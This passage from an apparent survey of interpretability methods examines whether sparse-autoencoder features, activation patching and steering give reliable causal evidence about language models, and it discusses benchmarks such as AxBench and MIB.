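The individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, but together the features covered much the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Replacing the activation's whole component in that plane has the same effect with either SAE, but the effect of replacing one feature depends on which SAE is used. Claims about the plane are therefore more secure than claims about a single feature in it.

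Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so researchers may be able to improve consistency with little loss in reconstruction quality.

Paulo and Belrose instead see a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful. This is a good defence of using features to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a particular feature is a variable in the network's computation.

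### Random features do almost as well on standard tests

One reason to believe in features is that people or language models can describe the texts that activate them. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues weakened this argument in 2025 when they trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that some of the resulting features still had plausible automatically generated descriptions. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so a convincing description can reflect patterns in the text alone.

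Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, they froze every feature's direction at its random starting value. In another, they froze the encoder's random starting weights, which largely determine which texts activate each feature. In a third, looser baseline, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher. The table compares the scores they report for these baselines with those of fully trained SAEs.

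| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most relevant to causal claims because it reports the results of interventions. If features with random parts do as well as fully trained ones, a successful intervention is weak evidence that training found the network's own variables.

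These baselines are only partly random, because training still adjusts the rest of the SAE. Even a direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that start. The results therefore show that the tests cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a much worse one, as Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, but not that trained features are meaningless.

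### Features that miss examples, and features the network can do without

People name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see similar texts that leave it inactive. To measure how often a feature is inactive on similar texts, Tian and colleagues showed a language model examples that activated the feature and asked for ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They tested a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features.

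Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts written by a language model, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, so flaws in the model's writing probably don't explain the misses. The 82 features are only about 6% of those tested, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded most of the SAE's features, including rare ones and ones that needed a longer context. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger.

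Low sensitivity mainly limits how far a causal claim generalises. If a feature labelled "harmful request" is active on only a fifth of harmful requests, ablating it might reveal why the model refused a request in that fifth, but not how the model recognises harm in the others.

A feature can also be active without being necessary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to a single word, because their expected effect is clear. They removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the logit of its word. In 178 of 208 layers across five models, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength.

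The effects were often small. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces the odds of the word by about 23%.

When Cho and colleagues removed a feature, the network could often make up for it. They read each layer's provisional prediction by applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream. With LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, the word's rank in these predictions stayed close to the original for 96–98% of the removed features. With GemmaScope, a similar set for Gemma models, the figure was 62–71% in two models and 91% in a third. The networks differed as well as the SAEs, so they may account for part of the contrast.

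Attention heads can be redundant too. In GPT-2 small, the heads that produce the right name have backups that take over when a researcher ablates them. Cho and colleagues' results are therefore a better argument against testing units one at a time than against using features. But they do show that researchers can't infer a feature's importance from its description, even for the simplest features.

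### What would settle the question?

Agreement between independently trained dictionaries would be useful evidence. Peng and colleagues prove that if a sparse dictionary reproduces every activation exactly, and the inputs combine its features in enough different ways, no other exact dictionary can be sparser. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs. Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that good dictionaries should converge.

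When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the features had close matches, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But the shared features could reflect patterns common to all text rather than anything the network uses. Training the same SAEs on a network with random weights would show how much of the agreement arises even when the network has learned nothing.

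Interventions are needed to show that the network uses a feature. A researcher could predict how the output should change when a feature takes its value from another prompt, then test this on new prompts. The researcher should also make and test predictions for neurons, features learned with other random seeds and features with random parts, using changes of equal size. If the predictions for the original feature were clearly the most accurate, that would be much better evidence than a successful intervention alone.

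It would also help to test dictionary methods on networks whose variables are already known, such as the tiny transformers Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. If a method cannot recover the variables of a program deliberately built into a network, there is little reason to trust the features it finds in other networks. Success would be less conclusive, because large trained networks may store their variables differently.

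The best unit may also differ between parts of a network. Inside an MLP, researchers can use neurons instead of learned features. Neurons form a privileged basis and leave no reconstruction error. The residual stream has no such basis, so researchers will still need a way to choose directions there even if neurons turn out to be the right units for MLPs.

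## Does patching isolate the effect of one component?

Researchers test their candidates by intervening on the network, whether they search its components, name a variable in advance or learn features. A patched run shows exactly what the network outputs when one value changes, but it is harder to determine how much of the change in output to credit to the component. In the small network with the output $Y = M + B + MB$, noising gave the mediator $M$ an effect of 4, and denoising gave it an effect of 2.

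The gap comes from the product $MB$. On the clean input, $M$ is 2 and $B$ is 1, so the product adds 2 to the output. If either takes its counterfactual value of 0, the product is 0. Noising sets $M$ to 0 while $B$ is still 1, so the measured effect of $M$ includes the whole product. Denoising restores $M$ to 2 while $B$ is 0, so the product stays at 0 and isn't part of the measured effect.

### Pure effect and interaction

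Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising measures this pure effect plus an interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

In the small network this is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the noising effect of 4 consists of a pure effect of 2 and an interaction of 2. The total effect of 5 is the sum of the pure indirect effect of 2, the pure direct effect of 1 and the interaction of 2. Pearl's two effects added up to only 3 because they omit the interaction.

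After noising, a researcher needs only one more run per mediator to calculate the interaction. But the interaction comes from $M$ and $B$ jointly, and there is no arithmetic reason to assign it to either one.

### Every component has a bypass

In a transformer, $B$ stands for everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, this is the rest of the residual stream, including the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Changing the prompt usually changes both the head's output and $B$, and later layers apply nonlinear functions to their sum.

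Let $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the component's output and in its bypass between the two prompts. If $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs, then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the later layers respond to the two changes additively, as they would if they were linear in that region. If the average curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter of its original size.

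Prompts that differ little should therefore produce little interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 between noising and denoising scores on subject-verb agreement. The correlation was about 0.51 when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name and the counterfactual prompt contained unrelated names. It was 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium.

The interaction nearly vanished on the name task too when the counterfactual prompts swapped words for similar ones. But all four induction heads then dropped out of the top 26 heads, although one had ranked second under noising with unrelated names. Using more similar prompts makes the scores easier to interpret but can hide part of the mechanism.

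### Heads that rank high by one method only

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the name task. The table shows five heads from the known circuit. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. Effects are changes in the logit difference, and ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
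|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in the counterfactual run brings back much of the preference for the right name, but replacing it in the clean run (noising) does little damage. L9H6 even looks harmful under noising. A researcher who kept only the heads with the largest noising effects would discard one of the three heads that copy the name.

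Denoising misses other heads, such as L5H5, which matters only when the rest of the clean computation is present. L5H5 helps to signal which name occurs twice, so that later heads can avoid it. The counterfactual prompt has different names and no repetition, so restoring that signal there does not favour "Mary".

These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than its mean. A head's average rank is therefore a poor guide to what it does on a particular prompt.

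The sign of a head's interaction also doesn't identify its role. The four backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, as expected of redundant heads, but replacing all the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02. Another backup, L10H2, has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were replaced. To learn which heads depend on one another, researchers have to replace them together.

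### Replacing more heads can do less damage

The logit difference fell by 4.75 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave all 26 heads in the circuit their counterfactual values, but by only 3.68 when they did this to all 144 heads. The drop was smaller with all 144 heads on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is replaced. Replacing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. The circuit and the outside heads have separate effects of 4.75 and 1.44, and an interaction of −2.52 makes their joint effect smaller than the sum. Faithfulness tests ablate the outside heads only while the circuit is running, so they don't measure what those heads do without it.

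Individual heads interact in the same way. L5H5 passes information to L8H6, and their noising effects are 1.08 and 1.21, but the effect of replacing both is about 0.50 less than the sum, because replacing one already disrupts the path they share. MLPs in the circuit for choosing a later year (as in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15") can show the opposite pattern. Ablating MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two, because each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

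A full account would need an interaction term for every set of two or more components, and the 26 heads alone form about 67 million such sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore treat large interactions as a warning rather than proposing to eliminate them. The warning is that a component's score depends on its context and that ranking components one at a time may miss something.

### Real causes that show no effect

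*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces these difficulties to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. The theory has trouble with overdetermination, in which two causes are present and either would have been enough. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it, then under this theory the breaking depends on neither rock.

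Suppose $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are all 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. The table shows what patching $A$ reveals under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Output | Noising effect of $A$ | Denoising effect of $A$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ or $B$ is enough | $\min(A + B, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A$ and $B$ are both needed | $AB$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ with $C$ is enough, and so is $B$ with $D$ | $\min(AC + BD, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

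Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends intervening in both directions, which detects $A$ in the first two arrangements. In the third, intervening on $A$ alone has no effect in either direction, and its interaction is also zero. Detecting $A$ there requires changing several units at once.

Redundant units in real networks may seldom hide each other's effects so completely. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant components usually each have a measurable effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative sets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

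Preemption is a related problem in which one cause keeps another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit. A lender denies her a loan because she is a woman and never checks her credit. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and denied the loan anyway. Her gender was the actual reason for the denial, but changing it would not have changed the outcome.

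The backup heads in GPT-2 small are the standard example of preemption in a language model. Mueller expects a simple ablation to find the primary cause and miss the backup. In the name circuit, however, noising also makes the primary heads look unimportant, because it measures only the part of their effect that the rest of the network fails to replace.

Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent whether something is alive. It removed a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then searched the remaining connections and found nothing with a faithfulness above 0.0005. This is good evidence against a separate backup circuit, though the search would have missed a backup that shares essential connections with the original.

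### Holding the backups still

Philosophers handle the loan case by holding part of the situation fixed. If the credit check still plays no part, as in reality, changing Alice's gender gets her the loan. The fixed variable is called a witness. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to networks in *Slaying the Hydra*. They replace one set of heads and hold some later heads at the values they had before the replacement, so that the later heads cannot compensate.

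Nobody knows in advance which heads to pin, so the method averages over many random choices. Under ordinary noising, the name movers in GPT-2 small scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With heads pinned as witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which fits the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned them.

The researchers avoid testing every set by learning which ones are worth testing. Each head has an adjustable score that determines how often it enters a set, and gradient descent raises the scores of heads whose sets have large effects. The sets start large to catch joint effects, then shrink during training to distinguish between their members. Across five tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method found better circuits than gradient-based attribution on two measures. Replacing its circuits damaged task performance more, and more of that damage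 was specific to the task.

Pinning later heads as witnesses measures what a head would contribute if those later heads could not react. In the real network they can react, so the result is not the head's one true effect. Pinning also creates a state that the network may never reach by itself, with name-mover activations from one prompt and backup activations from another.

### Activations the model would never produce

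Ordinary patching can also put a network in states it doesn't reach naturally. Suppose its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem. In language models, they found that adding average differences, reconstructing activations with an SAE and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

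The shift is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. It is a serious problem if it switches on a part of the network that was inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero:

$$u_1 = \max(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = \max(h_2 - 0.5,\ 0), \qquad u_3 = \max(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4,\ 0).$$

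Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this difference to the activations from class B.

| Case | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
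| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions appear to succeed because they produce the answer A, but in the first, the answer comes from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. This resembles the dormant paths that Makelov and colleagues found in subspace patching.

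This also affects interactions, because two of the four runs in the formula combine a component from one prompt with a bypass from another. Part of a measured interaction may therefore reflect how the network handles that unnatural mixture. The replacement value matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

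As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train alignments with a penalty on patched activations that are far from the average natural activation with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On the price-range task from the Alpaca study, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial task, alignments trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden path, and they have no general test for which shifts are harmful.

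### Prompts that differ in topic as well

Patching can also be done correctly but on the wrong prompts. If the toxic prompts are mostly about politics and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, patching between them will find components that respond to politics. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) treats topic as a confounder, a common cause of the prompt and the toxicity of the reply.

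They sorted prompts from a standard toxicity dataset into three topics and ran them through two models, with roughly 2 and 3 billion parameters. They then weighted the examples so that topic no longer predicted the prompt, and estimated how much of the effect on toxicity passed through each MLP. After this adjustment, the effect was spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in the smaller model. Topic may therefore have caused some of the apparent concentration of toxicity in a few layers.

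Fotouhi and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and there are reasons to doubt the results. They estimated the effects from recorded activations and did not check the estimates by intervening on the MLPs. Their method also assumes that any prompt could occur with any activation, but the prompt determines a network's activations. They reduced the activations and prompt descriptions to 25 dimensions to make this assumption less unrealistic.

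Calling topic a confounder is also questionable, because the prompt is the network's only input, so topic can influence the reply only as a property of the prompt. When researchers can run the network themselves, they can control for topic more directly by pairing toxic and harmless prompts on the same topic. They can also patch between harmless prompts on different topics to see which components respond to topic alone.

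### Which conclusions survive

Even when components interact, patching still measures how much replacing a component changed the output on the prompts tested. The swap from Texas to California, for example, still shows that changing those features can change the answer to "Sacramento". Conclusions about a component's importance are safer when noising and denoising agree, as they do for most of the ranking on subject-verb agreement and for the negative name mover L10H7. Wang and colleagues supported the groups in the name circuit with single-head scores, and also by replacing whole groups and checking what information the heads carried.

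A small noising effect is much weaker evidence. It doesn't show that a component is unimportant, and adding up such effects doesn't show what a circuit does as a whole. Also, even if one component affects a second and the second affects the output, the first may not affect the output. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. The boulder made her duck, and ducking saved her life, but the boulder didn't cause her to survive. Similarly, in a network with $B = A$ and $Y = B - A$, changing $A$ changes $B$, and changing $B$ alone changes $Y$, but changing $A$ leaves $Y$ at 0.

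By the same reasoning, a component can be essential to an explanation even if it has little effect on the output. Mueller re-examined a feature circuit for counting in Pythia-70M, in which the main succession feature had no incoming connections. By measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output, he traced it back through features for increasing sequences and lists of numbers to features for single numbers. The search also found features for a citation format, which may reflect the sample of text more than how the model counts.

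### Do features reduce interaction, or only move it?

If each feature represented a separate concept, their effects might simply add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* by removing different subsets of the 16 most active features on a prompt. They fitted a sum of individual effects to some subsets and measured how much of the variation in the output this sum failed to explain on others.

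For comparison, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into arbitrary directions that span the same space and have the same total. The sum left less variation unexplained for the features than for the rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left 2% unexplained for the features and 12% for the rotated directions. The features therefore interact less than arbitrary directions do, but some interaction remained in all 57 settings tested.

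How components interact can also depend on the text. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in some layers, removing two French features together harmed predictions of French text more than the two separate removals combined. For Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive, although the effects on Japanese were close to zero.

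Ma and colleagues changed features at one layer and one token and kept the error term and all other features fixed, so their results don't show that features remove interaction from the network as a whole. A better dictionary can attribute more of the total effect to individual features. But every dictionary divides up the same activation, so none can change how the whole activation interacts with its bypass or stop later layers from compensating.

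A fuller test would compare features, neurons, heads and rotated directions on the same pairs of prompts, using changes that have the same joint effect. Researchers would noise and denoise each unit, then change groups of units within and across layers, counting the error term as a unit. If features reduce interaction, their separate effects should predict joint effects on new prompts, including across layers, better than the other units' separate effects do. If the features look additive only while the error term and later layers stay fixed, the dictionary has only moved the interaction to where the experiment doesn't measure it.

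## Which methods work better when the concept is named in advance?

When researchers know which concept they are looking for, they can compare methods on the same task, such as detecting the concept, steering the model towards it, or locating the variable that represents it. Several large comparisons have done this since 2025. Supervised methods usually beat SAE features, but the size of the gap depends on how researchers choose the features and set the strength of an intervention.

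### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and took the activation at the last token in layer 20. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

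Testing many SAEs and reporting only the best one would make SAEs look good partly by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then runs it on the test data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this person's results.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful with poor data, because a probe has less to learn when a feature already represents the concept.

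| Difficulty | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Adding SAE probes brought no average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Adding SAE probes brought no average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probes did no better than logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Eight tasks, with changes such as translation | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

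One feature shows why the SAE probes could fail on changed texts. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all and scored only 0.64 on French texts.

One result favoured SAEs. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. A classifier with only one feature may be less able to learn the mistakes in its training labels. But logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, so discovering the problem didn't require an SAE.

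Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that weak baselines explain this result. In their tests, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when every method used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens.

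### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering, which means changing activations so that the model's text includes a chosen concept. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and strengthened the concept's direction while it answered. A second language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. For each concept, they used half the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other half to test it.

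The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | What it does | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
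| SAE, by description | Uses the feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, by labels | Uses the feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction that separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples closed about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and the best method. For many concepts, the SAE therefore had a useful feature, but choosing by automatic description had selected a different one. Wu and colleagues agree that poor descriptions are partly responsible. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the detection test, so the test may not require much understanding of a concept.

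Detection performance was a poor predictor of steering performance. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, and using labels to choose the SAE feature did not improve steering. This fits the earlier warning that a probe's success doesn't show what the network uses.

Prompting was the best way to steer, but that is weak evidence of how the network represents concepts, because chat models learn to follow instructions during training. Comparing SAE features with differences in means is more informative, since both methods use a single direction. The difference in means did better, but both scores were low.

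### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly promote certain words in the output. In Gemma-2, input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few features do both.

To find features of the second kind, they multiply a feature's direction by the model's final matrix and list the 20 tokens whose scores it raises most. They then strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate an output score from the probability of whichever of these tokens the model now ranks highest. One feature that responded strongly to the word "primary" had an output score close to zero. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been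 "primary". A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81 and could steer the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores and compared the rest with the published results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
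| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it came from the rerun rather than the filter. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Each concept in AxBench comes from one feature, so removing a feature seems to remove its concept from the test. The published scores for the other methods cover all the concepts, including those on which SAEs do poorly.

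In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the descriptions instead. They matched SAE features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting. Selecting features by output score improved steering only modestly further, so accurate descriptions may matter more than this filter.

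Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each feature, using about 15 responses to choose each strength, while AxBench used five. They present the separate tuning itself as a difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength for every concept too. Jørgensen and Hansen also needed labelled posts, and kept only concepts with a well-matched feature. Their results show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for every concept someone might name.

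A concept may also be split across several features. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe tend to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests adding them to the selection.

### What counts as equal strength?

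Two interventions can differ in effect because one uses a better direction or because one makes a larger change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* that the comparison can depend on how researchers match the strengths. They kept the model, the SAE's feature directions and the chosen features fixed, but calculated the feature activations in two ways, with the SAE's own encoder and with a fitting procedure. They then patched these features between singular and plural sentences to see whether the model's preferred verb changed.

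One test used 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B. The patch built with the encoder's activations made the model prefer the other sentence's verb in 175 cases. The fitted patch, scaled to the same overall size, did so in 164 of those cases and one other. The average difference between the two patches' effects was 0.181 logits. Scaling the fitted patch to shift the model's output probabilities by the same total amount instead reduced this difference to 0.021 logits, and the model then preferred the same verb under both patches in every case.

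No single way of matching strengths was always best. On 24 inputs about gender agreement, the effects were closest when Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the patch separately at each token. Matching the shift in output probabilities uses the same output that the experiment is testing, so they treat it as a diagnostic and not as a way to find the true effect.

They compared SAE interventions only with one another, so they did not show that AxBench's ranking is wrong. AxBench tests each method at its own best strength, which makes sense for someone choosing a steering tool. It doesn't show which method would be most precise if they all changed the activations or output by the same amount.

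### Locating a known variable

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), has separate tracks for variables and circuits. In the variable track, each method looks for a variable from a given algorithm, and interchange interventions test what it finds. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found the carry variable, replacing the carry's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32.

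The table shows the percentage of such swaps that gave the predicted answer in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. The last column gives results for the better of two non-linear versions of distributed alignment search (DAS) from a competition held after the benchmark's release, as reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features | Whole activation | Non-linear DAS |
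|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 | 70 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 | 53 |
| Position of the correct choice | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 | 81 |
| Letter of the correct choice | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 | 95 |

DAS and raw coordinates both beat SAE features on every variable in the table. The exception among the published results was the carry in Gemma-2 2B, where all three methods scored between 31% and 33%.

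The researchers used the algorithm's predictions to select the best set of coordinates or SAE features, so these methods were also supervised. But they could only select from existing units, whereas DAS could construct its own directions. The SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates, which is a bad sign for SAEs because those coordinates come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

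The non-linear methods did much better than DAS on continents and countries. However, the competition's organisers repeat Sutter and colleagues' warning about flexible alignments and ask for more controls. The simpler non-linear method did about as well as the more flexible one on most variables, but this doesn't rule out the problem they warn about.

### Locating a known circuit

In the track for circuits, each method scores the network's components or connections, and the researchers build circuits of increasing size from the highest scores. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of all connections, the benchmark calculates

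$$\text{performance} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that harm the model's answers, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every circuit size, the performance score would be 1.5, better than the full model's 1, but the distance from the full model would be 0.5 because the two behave differently.

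Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, its circuits had a distance of 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.02 in Qwen-2.5 (lower is better), compared with more than 0.7 for random circuits. Patching every edge individually gave 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, individual patching ranked the edges worse than random scores did.

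This is surprising because attribution patching only approximates what individual patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual patching did worse because it is so slow that they had to use fewer examples. They add that scoring each edge separately misses interactions between edges.

In the later competition, averaging the scores of four methods achieved 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Another team removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This worked well on several tasks but badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. None of the methods in their results used SAE features as the units of a circuit, so this track doesn't show whether features make better circuits than components do.

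### Why supervised methods have an advantage

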